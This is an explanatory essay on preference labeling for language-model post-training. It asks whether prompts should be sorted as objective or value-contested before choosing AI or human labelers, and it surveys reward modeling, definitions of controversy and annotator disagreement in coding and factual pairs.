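# Classifying prompts as objective or value-contested before choosing who labels the preferences

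## Preference labels and the decision to use an AI labeler

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. At that point it can continue a passage, but nothing yet makes it answer a question helpfully or refuse a dangerous request. Developers then adjust its behaviour in post-training, much of which relies on comparing responses. In preference labeling, a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the winner more likely. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

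At first, people provided most preference labels. Developers now often use another language model, an AI labeler, because it is fast and very cheap. Some prompts have an answer that everyone concerned will accept, while others divide people according to their values. One proposal is to use the AI labeler for prompts with a right answer and people for the rest. What this could gain or lose depends on what a label is and how training uses it.

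### From a comparison to an assistant

The basic unit is the preference pair, one prompt with two candidate responses. For the prompt "Should I tell my sister that I dislike her fiancé?", response A might recommend candour and response B keeping quiet. An annotator (a person who judges responses) reads both and chooses A or B, and that choice is the label. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 articles on training with human feedback and found that developers commonly generate several outputs per prompt, hire crowdworkers to compare them, and fit a reward model to the comparisons. Most of the rating forms had no option for "neither of these is good".

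A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward r. Annotators never supply such numbers, only winners, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since logistic(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts that a judge will pick A 69% of the time. Scores of 5.2 and 4.4 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters. If the label is A, training widens the gap a little, and if it is B, training narrows the gap by a larger step because the model gave B a lower probability. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they fit the labels best.

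Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward of the assistant's responses minus β times a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. In theory, the best solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. If the reference model produced A and B equally often and β is 1, the reward gap of 0.8 leaves the assistant producing A 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A become e^8, or almost 3,000 to one. A small reward gap can therefore make the assistant choose the same response almost every time. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, most often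 with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, DPO aims at the same solution, so the labels affect the assistant in the same way.

### What a majority vote removes

Developers who can afford it ask several annotators about the same pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose five people judge the pair about the sister, and three pick A while two pick B. All five then pick A for a pair on the boiling point of water at sea level, where response A gives 100 °C and response B gives 90 °C. After majority voting, both pairs are labeled "A", and the training data has no record that the annotators split on the first pair and agreed on the second.

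Under this formula, if the developers had kept the 3–2 split as five separate labels, the best-fitting reward gap would be ln(3/2), about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance that a labeler prefers A. Once the vote merges those labels into one, a larger gap always fits slightly better, as it does for the 5–0 pair. Only the other pairs and the limits of training keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

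Keeping the votes still does not fully solve the problem. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.41 gives odds of (3/2)^10, or about 58 to one, so the assistant would recommend candour about 98% of the time even though two in five people preferred the other advice. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept that a single answer is useful when a system eventually has to choose an action. But they object that alignment methods often only find one broadly acceptable response, which is a different task from representing the range of preferences in a population.

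So human labels can preserve disagreement only if someone collects more than one judgment and stores them separately. Kirk and colleagues similarly criticize the literature they reviewed for often assuming that preferences are stable, universal and objective.

### How an AI labeler produces a label

The reference point for AI labeling is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study that first appeared in 2023. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The study is old now, but it shows the mechanism more openly than most later recipes do. The labeler was PaLM 2, a general-purpose model with no special training for labeling.

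The AI labeler's input began with a preamble of a few sentences describing the task, in some versions close to the rating instructions that human annotators receive. Worked examples sometimes followed. Then came the text to be judged with the two candidate responses, and the input ended with "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "1" and "2" (a token is the unit of text that a model predicts) and rescaled them to sum to one, rather than having the model write an answer.

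AI labelers tend to favor a response because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If A scores 0.7 when listed first and 0.5 when listed second, the label is [0.6, 0.4]. In some runs they also had the labeler write out its reasoning before choosing, which usually brought the labels somewhat closer to human ones. They trained the reward model directly on these soft labels.

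A soft label of [0.6, 0.4] gives the probabilities a single model assigns to two tokens after reading one set of instructions. It is not equivalent to a 3–2 vote, and no one has shown that it tracks how a population would split.

The AI labels matched the human choice on 78% of summary comparisons and on roughly 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The summary figure is slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people that an earlier study found, but the summary comparisons included only pairs on which annotators preferred one side with high confidence. That filter removes most of the pairs that would resemble contested prompts. The result after training was stronger. When people compared summaries from an assistant trained on AI labels with summaries from one trained on human labels, they chose each equally often.

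Newer pipelines are simpler in form. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) contains a labeling prompt for Google's Gemini 3 Flash that lists five criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and instructs the model to be impartial and pick a winner, A or B. The labeler therefore has no way to report that the better response depends on who is asking. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 verdicts per pair from an open model, Qwen-3-32B, shuffled the order each time, and kept the majority. The vote reduces the effect of the model's inconsistency but doesn't add a second point of view.

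### How common AI labels are

Lambert writes in *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides that cites posts from May 2026, that AI feedback "became the default" after some early debate. He estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and more than $10, and an AI label less than a cent. He adds that the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that no study has mapped the right balance of human and AI data across all domains. Xia and colleagues also describe AI labels as increasingly replacing human ones.

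The share of AI labels in public preference data depends on whether one counts datasets or pairs. *JudgeProfile* (2026) groups 11 preference datasets by the origin of their labels, and only two, UltraFeedback and Nectar, have AI-generated labels. But AI labels can make up most of the pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs to train a family of reward models, and only about a million went through the stage that involved people. Models did all the labeling and filtering of the rest.

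Cost explains the shift to AI labelers. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human-labeled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs one to two cents, then compared the two sources at equal budgets. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three model families, and it never caught up on summarization. A language model scored the final evaluation, though. Two of the researchers checked that judge on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

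### Two preference functions

Xia and colleagues offer a notation that keeps the two kinds of label apart. For a prompt X and two responses Y¹ and Y², let

g(Y¹, Y² | X) = the probability that a human evaluator prefers Y¹

g̃(Y¹, Y² | X) = the probability that the AI evaluator prefers Y¹

A human label Z is one draw from g: it equals 1 if the person picked Y¹ and 0 otherwise. An AI label Ẑ is one draw from g̃. A typical project has n pairs with human labels and a much larger number N with AI labels. The AI labels are biased wherever g̃ differs from g, and labeling more pairs with the same model does nothing to shrink that difference. The authors list known causes, including a taste for longer answers and for text by models similar to the judge. (They go on to estimate the bias from the human-labeled pairs and subtract it, a correction that belongs with the measurement of routing errors.)

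For the boiling-point pair, g might be 0.99 and g̃ 0.98, so it hardly matters who supplies the label. For the sister pair, g might be 0.6 but g̃ 0.95, because the labeler prefers the candid answer nearly every time. The training labels then almost all favour candour, even though the population is divided.

The notation can also hide errors about particular groups, because g averages over everybody. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that reverses the groups, giving 0.2 and 0.8, still matches the overall 50–50 split, so it has no bias when judged by the average alone, even though it is wrong about both groups.

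Banerjee and colleagues give a rough indication of how consistently a single model gives the same verdict. On average, 91.9% of their labeler's 32 votes on a helpfulness pair matched its majority verdict, as did 88.1% on a summarization pair. Any two of its votes on the same pair therefore agreed at least about 85% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for summarization. The two human judges agreed with each other on 80% and 60% of items. The items differed and the human sample was tiny, so the helpfulness gap could easily be chance, but the summarization gap is harder to explain that way. This pattern fits a rule of thumb that Lambert reports from the early debates, that human data are noisy but have little bias and AI data are the reverse.

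That rule is the best short argument for sorting prompts. A consistent labeler helps when a prompt has a right answer, because noise in the labels is then only a nuisance. When people's values differ, some of what looks like noise is real disagreement that developers should be measuring.

### Sorting prompts before labeling them

Here, a prompt is objective if its responses can be ranked by a standard that everyone concerned accepts, such as a passing test or a checkable fact. A prompt is contested if informed people prefer different responses because their values or needs differ, not because some of them made a mistake. Researchers draw this line in several competing ways. The proposal has three steps.

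1. Classify the prompt. A router, meaning a rule or a classifier, marks each prompt as objective or contested before anyone judges a response.
2. Choose the label source. Objective prompts go to the AI labeler and contested prompts go to annotators, preferably several per pair.
3. Merge the labels. Both piles return to one training set, from which the developers fit the reward model or train the assistant directly.

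The router can be as simple as a yes/no question to a language model. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses such a question to separate requests for opinion, advice or creative work from requests for a verifiable answer, though it does so to filter a dataset, not to assign labelers. Sorting by dataset would take even less work, but *JudgeProfile* notes that whole datasets do not divide cleanly into subjective and objective judgments.

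Most existing routers between people and models sort by something other than whether a prompt is objective or value-contested. The routing prompt in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sends questions to the AI by default and to a person only where lay people clearly outperform it. Lambert cites work that sends the hard items to people. Measuring accuracy or difficulty presupposes a right answer, so a router built on either could send an easy but contested prompt to the AI labeler.

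A rough calculation shows the benefit of the second step. Language models tagged about 75% of Liu and colleagues' pairs as objective. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, one human label on each of 100,000 pairs costs $130,000. If 75,000 of those pairs are objective, AI labels for them cost under $1,500, and the rest of the $130,000 pays for nearly four human annotators on each contested pair, where a single judgment is least informative.

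In the human-agreement analysis of Liu and colleagues, labels from models alone scored 75% on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones, while labels from annotators alone scored 81% and 76%. The drop on subjective pairs was 12 points for the AI labels and 5 for the human labels, which supports using AI labelers for objective prompts rather than value-contested ones. But the human labels also scored higher on objective pairs, so on these numbers the reason to use an AI labeler is its lower price. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may have closed that gap. A mixed procedure, in which models labeled with human-labeled examples in view, beat both on both kinds of pair (93% and 84%) without strictly dividing the work between models and people.

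If the developers collapse the annotators' votes into a majority label when they merge the two sets of labels, they discard the information about disagreement that they paid to collect. Mixing sources also doesn't automatically help. Banerjee and colleagues trained on blends of human and synthetic data at a fixed budget, and on average the blends did not beat the better source alone. Lee and colleagues combined human and AI labels and saw no gain over human labels alone. Neither team sorted the prompts by kind, so their results don't test the proposal to do so before choosing a labeler.

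The router can make two kinds of error. It can send an objective prompt to people, which wastes money and introduces ordinary human error, and a few wrong votes may then look like a difference in values. It can also send a contested prompt to the AI labeler. This second error, a miss, is more troublesome because the resulting label looks like any other and there is no second judgment to contradict it. When Liu and colleagues had people check 500 of their automatic tags, the objectivity tag was right 87.4% of the time. About one prompt in eight was therefore misclassified, but the figure doesn't show how many of these errors were misses.

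## What makes a prompt objective or contested

Routing prompts to different labelers requires a definition of "contested." Researchers have used at least five, mostly for purposes other than choosing a labeler, such as filtering datasets or finding out who considers a text offensive. These definitions give the same result for easy cases like arithmetic but differ on many ordinary prompts.

### Five definitions

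By the simplest definition, a prompt is contested if it has no checkable answer. *CompassVerifier* (2025), a paper on models that grade other models' answers, uses "objective judgment" to mean comparing a response with a known correct answer. Subjective judgment typically applies where there is no such answer and the grader has to weigh qualities such as usefulness or creativity. By this definition, arithmetic, dates and code with tests are objective, and most advice is contested. The definition is harder to apply when the right answer depends on who is asking. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, lists "Do I need a visa for Japan?" among its purely objective questions. Each traveller's question has a definite answer, but annotators with different passports could correctly pick different responses.

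Under a closely related definition, a prompt is contested if a good reply requires a subjective judgment. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses a yes/no question of this kind to filter prompts, because correctness would have decided most comparisons on prompts with a correct answer. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives a more precise test, in which a query is subjective if it invites a judgment of taste or value without giving criteria. "Which smartphone is the best right now?" and "Should I learn Rust or Go?" are subjective, while a question about the battery capacity of an iPhone 13 is not. Presumably "Which smartphone has the longest battery life?" would also be objective, since it contains its own criterion.

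This definition can flag many prompts. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude 3.5 Haiku applied a similar test to 700,000 conversations and classed 44% as subjective. The researchers note that many subjective discussions about software reflect technical preferences more than deeper values, so a router built on this definition would send annotators many prompts that don't involve anyone's values.

Public controversy is a third possibility. Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues (2023), in *DELPHI*, a project at Apple, had annotators rate questions from the website Quora on two separate scales. One was how likely a question was to provoke a strong emotional reaction from the general public, and the other was how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. Crossing the two scales gives four quadrants, which the researchers illustrate with these questions:

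| | Opinions divide | Opinions mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Strong emotion | "Does God exist?" | "Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason?" |
| Weak emotion | "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" | "Is the Earth flat?" |

DELPHI labels a question controversial only if it scores high on both scales. A router that copied this label would send the dog question to the AI labeler, even though no answer to it is wrong. The opinion scale matters more for choosing a labeler, and the emotion scale is perhaps best used as a rough guide to how much people would mind a one-sided answer. The annotators also estimated public opinion rather than giving their own answers, so the labels record their beliefs about how much people disagree.

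Opinion can be measured more directly where polls exist. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, define the contention of a topic as the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population hold conflicting stances. If a share p takes one side and everyone else takes the other, that chance is 2p(1 − p). It can't exceed one half, so they rescale it:

contention = 4p(1 − p)

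A 50–50 split scores 1, a 60–40 split scores 0.96, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. People with no stance don't conflict with anyone, so a population with 30% on each side and 40% undecided also scores 0.36. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues treat importance as a separate dimension, since people can argue fiercely over trivial things, such as the colour of a dress in a viral photograph.

Under the fourth definition, a prompt is contested if annotators disagree about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets in which three to five people had judged each preference pair. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators chose different winners, excluding pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. This is the only one of the five definitions that needs no theory of why people differ. But it requires votes, so a router that has to choose annotators before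 any votes exist can only predict whether they will disagree.

Finally, a prompt can be contested because groups of people differ systematically. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) studied ratings of unsafe chatbot conversations and offensive social media posts. Their group association index divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference.

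In Wu and Bodhwani's example, one group chooses option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If agreement is measured as the simple probability that two votes match, two members of the same group agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and members of different groups agree 32% of the time, so the index is about 2.1. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.5, both figures would be 50% and the index would be 1. The overall vote is 50–50 in both cases. To check that an index above 1 isn't due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and count how often a random grouping gives an index at least as high.

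This definition leaves out differences that don't follow group lines. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that group identity does not consistently predict how an individual will label, and that demographic attributes explain little on tasks with low social stakes.

### Six prompts under each definition

Only some of the cells below rest on direct evidence. The DELPHI researchers classified the Earth, dog and God questions themselves, and annotators disagreed over a pair of responses about Schrödinger's cat. The remaining cells are inferences from the definitions.

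| Prompt | No checkable answer | Reply needs judgment | Divides the public and stirs emotion | Annotators disagree | Groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function that passes these unit tests | Objective | Objective | Objective | Depends on the pair | Objective |
| Is the Earth flat? | Objective | Objective | Objective | Mostly objective | Objective |
| Which dog breed is most cheerful? | Contested | Contested | Objective | Contested | Probably objective |
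| Does God exist? | Contested | Depends on the reply | Contested | Depends on the pair | Contested |
| Explain Schrödinger's cat | Objective | Objective | Objective | Contested | Perhaps, by expertise |
| Which country does this disputed territory belong to? | Depends on the meaning | Objective in form | Depends on the public | Depends on the annotators | Contested |

Annotators come closest to agreeing unanimously on the coding task and the flat-Earth question. A unit test can rank two functions only if one passes and the other fails. If both pass, annotators may still disagree about whether to prefer the shorter or the better-commented one. Likewise, annotators who agree that the Earth is round could disagree about the length or tone of two correct answers.

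The dog question counts as contested under three definitions. It isn't contested under the public-controversy definition, because nobody gets upset about it, and probably isn't under the group definition, because there is no obvious reason for age groups or nationalities to favour different breeds. Even the annotators' disagreement may be about something other than breeds. In one of the datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, annotators split over two responses to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response had 356 words and the other had 53, and the researchers attributed the split to verbosity.

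No accepted test settles whether God exists, but how much subjective judgment a reply to that question needs depends on the kind of reply. A summary of the main arguments needs much less than a yes or a no. Annotator disagreement also depends on the kind of reply. Believers and atheists will disagree about whether a response that affirms God's existence is better than one that denies it, but both groups might prefer the clearer of two balanced summaries.

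A request to explain Schrödinger's cat is the hardest case for a router to classify. The content of the thought experiment is well documented, and *Values in the Wild* classes a comparable request, to explain photosynthesis, as mostly objective. Yet annotators disagreed about two acceptable explanations. One presented the cat as a problem for the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other spoke more simply of absurd consequences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to complexity, because the responses suited readers with different backgrounds. The prompt is contested because those readers have different needs, and a router built on any of the first three definitions would miss this.

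The definitions differ most on the disputed territory. We can check who administers it, but who rightfully owns it depends on which treaty or government one recognises. The ownership question is still phrased as a factual one. The labeling instructions in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), written for detecting subjective sentences, count factual information as objective "even if the information is debatable or controversial". By that standard, "the territory belongs to X" is an objective sentence.

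An AI labeler may well treat the answer as a fact too. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced 726 questions on 251 disputed territories in 49 languages and found that models of the time reported geopolitical facts differently depending on the language of the question. Whether the public is divided also depends on which public one means. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of an unrelated system also called Delphi, gives the example of gun control, which is controversial in the United States but barely debated in Denmark.

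### Why disagreement does not make a prompt subjective

*JudgeProfile* defines subjectivity as variation in judgments that have no unique objective ground truth, and adds that disagreement alone does not establish it. A prompt that divides annotators is therefore not necessarily contested. Suppose two annotators prefer responses that give different dates for the same battle. A reference book shows that one of them is wrong, and there is no reason to preserve that person's vote as a perspective. If the annotators disagree about whether a response is detailed enough or suitably cautious, there may be no correct answer to look up.

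Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, put the same distinction on a scale. Tasks at one end have answers that are explicit in the material, such as how often the name Susan occurs in a document, so a different count is a mistake. Guidelines can define tasks in the middle well, but these tasks still contain ambiguities, such as what an unclear photograph shows. For tasks at the far end, such as identifying sexist language, people draw on their own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll want to keep the resulting disagreement. They also warn that people make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks too.

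Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to individual preference. But among the response pairs they examined that annotators disagreed on, they linked 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other to errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or considered less serious.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Two annotators with identical tastes who were this inconsistent would often appear to disagree.

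Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes cannot reveal the cause of a split. A 50–50 vote on a pair could come from everyone choosing at random, from two camps with fixed and opposing preferences, or from people who have no preference but must pick something because the form requires it. All three produce the same votes, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

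Asking the same people twice does help:

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2

D_diff is the chance that two different annotators choose different winners, and D_same is the chance that one annotator does so when asked twice. τ measures persistent disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If annotators choose at random, both chances are 50%, so τ is 0. If they split into two equal, firm camps, different people still disagree 50% of the time but nobody changes their mind, so τ is 1. If nobody has a preference, τ is again 0, and only a "no preference" button would distinguish this case from random choice. Developers can average away noise, personalise the assistant when there are two camps, and ask for more information when people have no preference.

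The practical difficulty is the number of labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per comparison and up to 64 repeats, whereas the datasets in *Diverging Preferences* have three to five annotators per pair. Developers could realistically collect repeats for only a sample of prompts, to learn how much of the disagreement in their data is noise. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a less demanding check for a task in which annotators judge how two sentences relate. Annotators explain their labels and later review their own explanations, and a label counts as an error if they reject all of their own explanations for it.

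But neither method detects a mistake that someone sincerely believes. A committed flat-Earther would choose the same response every time and stand by the explanation. Repeated questions therefore separate firm views from noise, but developers still need an external check to tell whether a firm view reflects a value or a false belief.

### Why agreement does not make a prompt objective

Agreement among annotators doesn't show that a prompt is objective either, because they may all share one outlook. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree and succeeded, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that, and the agreement reflected the coding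 scheme more than the programmes.

Whether an issue is contested depends on the population, and the formula of Dori-Hacohen and colleagues makes this dependence explicit. They compared polls of American adults with polls of American scientists on 13 issues, including climate change and vaccines. It seems right to let the scientists' answers decide whether a question counts as objective if the question is whether a vaccine works. But the poll question about vaccines was whether all children should be required to have them or parents should be able to decide. Medical knowledge is relevant to that question but doesn't settle it, so scientists who agreed on an answer might simply share a view about parental authority. A router that sorts by topic would treat both vaccine questions the same way, although an expert can check the answer to only one of them.

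DELPHI also used a deliberately limited group of annotators, all native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe. They estimated opinion in the "Western world". Sun and colleagues suggest that controversy labels should carry an expiry date, because public disputes change. An objective label from DELPHI therefore means that these annotators did not expect a dispute in the West in 2023.

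AI labelers may be the narrowest pool of labelers, even when a developer uses several models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) presents eight example items. On the four objective items, when the AI judges agreed with each other, they also agreed with people. On the four subjective items, the AI judges gave too little weight, or none, to considerations such as whether a person could afford the advice or needed reassurance. Eight examples are too few to show how common this problem is, but they show why a developer shouldn't declare a prompt objective just because three models gave it the same label.

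### One prompt, many pairs

The proposed router reads only the prompt, but annotators disagree about pairs of responses, and the same prompt can produce some pairs they agree on and others they don't. For example, people with different backgrounds may well disagree about which of the two explanations of Schrödinger's cat is better. If one were replaced with a response claiming that Schrödinger really did poison a cat, informed annotators would agree that the other was better.

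How the pairs of replies are generated affects how contested a prompt appears. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, annotators never see the choice they disagree about.

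Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about everyday prompts and ran 21 models on the same prompts. People's preferences spread widely between secular and traditional values, and between valuing self-expression and valuing security, but the models' replies did not. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled replies included a traditional reply, and only 30% included one that favoured security. When the researchers told a model to write four responses representing diverse values, those figures rose to 60% and 53%. A developer who relied on ordinary samples could therefore see annotators agree on a prompt that divides the population.

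As models improve, the standard that makes a prompt objective can stop ranking their responses. Suppose a model's code passes the unit tests 60% of the time. There is a 48% chance that exactly one of two independent attempts passes (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and for those pairs the test results determine the winner. If the pass rate rises to 95%, that chance drops to 9.5%. In about 90% of pairs both attempts pass, and the labeler has to choose on some other ground, such as readability or length. People may agree on that choice too, but the tests can't settle it.

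A flag on the prompt can still record whether the main question has an accepted standard and whether a given population is known to split over it. Reading the whole question also works better than sorting by topic because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a question about a controversial topic may not be controversial itself. Developers can use the flag to request candidate responses from both sides of a split and recruit several annotators before anyone labels a pair.

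A prompt-level flag can at most estimate how often pairs of responses to that prompt will divide people, given a particular model writing the responses and a particular population judging them. If developers change the model, the estimate may no longer hold. The flag cannot show whether two particular responses differ on the contested point, or whether they differ in length, format or assumed knowledge on a prompt with no contested point. Once both responses exist, developers could also classify the pair itself, which would require a way to predict disagreement from the text.

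## Disagreement inside coding and factual prompts

When both responses to a coding or factual prompt are correct, annotators have to choose between them for some other reason, and they often choose differently. A router that sorts by subject would still send almost all coding and factual prompts to the AI labeler, because such prompts seem to have a right answer.

### How often annotators split, and over what

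The most detailed count comes from *Diverging Preferences*. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets whose developers had released only merged labels. MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point difference as slight and a difference of two or more as significant.

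A pair doesn't count as diverging if the annotators who disagree have only slight preferences. Suppose three HelpSteer2 annotators score responses A and B as 4 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 4. The first two prefer different responses, but only slightly, so the pair doesn't count. It would count if the second annotator had given 2 and 4. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A stricter count, limited to pairs where some annotators significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B, gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2.

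The rating form may explain part of the gap between the datasets. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses. They scored each response alone from 1 to 5, and at another time they picked the better response and marked how much better it was. Each form produced strong disagreement on 10 to 13% of the items, but mostly on different items. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 would mean that both forms flagged exactly the same items. Only two students judged each item, so chance accounts for some of the mismatch. Still, the prompts that divided people in one dataset are a weak guide to which prompts will divide them in another.

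Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators diverge, and listed ten causes. To test these categories, three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement. The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What the annotators chose between |
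|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 words on gold and silver necklaces |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings, to compare two styles of hot pot |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | A description of a PostgreSQL server or an imitation of one |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Answers to a number theory question, one of which named the wrong algorithm |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
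| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Refusal against refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Advice on physically disciplining a pet, or a warning against it |
| Compliance against refusal | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, or a refusal |
| Capabilities | 4% | 4% | An attempt at a garbled arithmetic problem, or a claim that it has no answer |

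Two of the rows about safety and refusals are above zero in MultiPref but zero in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. Verbosity, format, underspecified tasks, complexity and errors appear in both datasets, and all can easily affect a technical prompt. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the server's virtues and another printed the database's command prompt and waited for input. The second seems closer to the request, but it's unclear from the prompt what the user wanted. The answer to the garbled arithmetic problem "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" is 20, but annotators disagreed over whether a response should attempt it.

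Zhang and colleagues attributed more than 75% of the disagreements to factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts. But they inferred the causes from the responses, so they may have attributed a disagreement to a visible difference in length when a subtle error caused it. With samples this small, each percentage could be off by about ten points. The taxonomy also combines all kinds of prompts, so it doesn't show how often people disagree about code or facts.

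Annotators agreed more closely in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) than in MultiPref or HelpSteer2. Its weighted kappa is 0.890, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 judgments of response pairs, and specialists annotated the code subset (22% of the total) and the science and mathematics subset (12%).

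The high agreement may arise because specialists mostly agree about technical responses. The pairs may also have been easier to judge, since annotators of the code subset mostly reported strong preferences. High agreement in a published dataset may also partly reflect which judgments its developers kept. The public release of the earlier HelpSteer2, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them.

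### When both programs work

In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied coding preferences that correctness can't decide. They assembled 2,944 pairs of correct Python solutions that differ in one of four qualities: the amount of commenting, the division into separate functions, computational complexity or readability. They recruited 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds. Three of them judged each pair on a six-point scale with no middle option, from 0 (a strong preference for A) to 5 (a strong preference for B).

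Both versions in one of these pairs compute Fibonacci numbers, the sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Both use a function that calls itself to get the two earlier numbers. Version A has one short comment, and version B explains nearly every step. One expert rated the pair 5 and the other two rated it 1. A majority vote would record a win for A and discard the 5, the strongest opinion of the three.

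People can disagree about this pair without anyone being wrong. Someone learning recursion might want the explanations in B, while an experienced programmer might find that they clutter the file. Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 professional coders, who confirmed that company and project requirements influence all four qualities. These are differences in need, so the pair is contested by the definition used here, even though the prompt looks objective.

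More tests wouldn't help rank the two versions. If a user asks for number 0, the printed function calls itself with −1 and −2, gets no value back from either call, and crashes when it tries to add them. A stricter test suite would catch this bug, but both versions share this logic, so both would fail.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used choices that developers made between two AI suggestions while working, in autocompletion, code editing and programming chats. Annotators also judged 30 examples from each setting, and their majority matched the developer's choice on 83% of autocompletions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits. With so few examples, the true figure for edits could be anywhere from about a half to over four fifths. The annotators may also have lacked context that the developer had, such as the team's conventions. Even a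 careful human majority may therefore be a poor substitute for the person who has to use the code.

### Splitting the label in two

These examples suggest labeling a technical pair in two steps. The notation of Xia and colleagues, in which g is the probability that a person prefers the first response, extends naturally to this case. Let c(Y) be 1 if response Y passes an agreed check and 0 if it fails, and let h be the share of people who prefer Y¹ when the check doesn't separate the two. The target for training is then:

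- 1, if c(Y¹) = 1 and c(Y²) = 0
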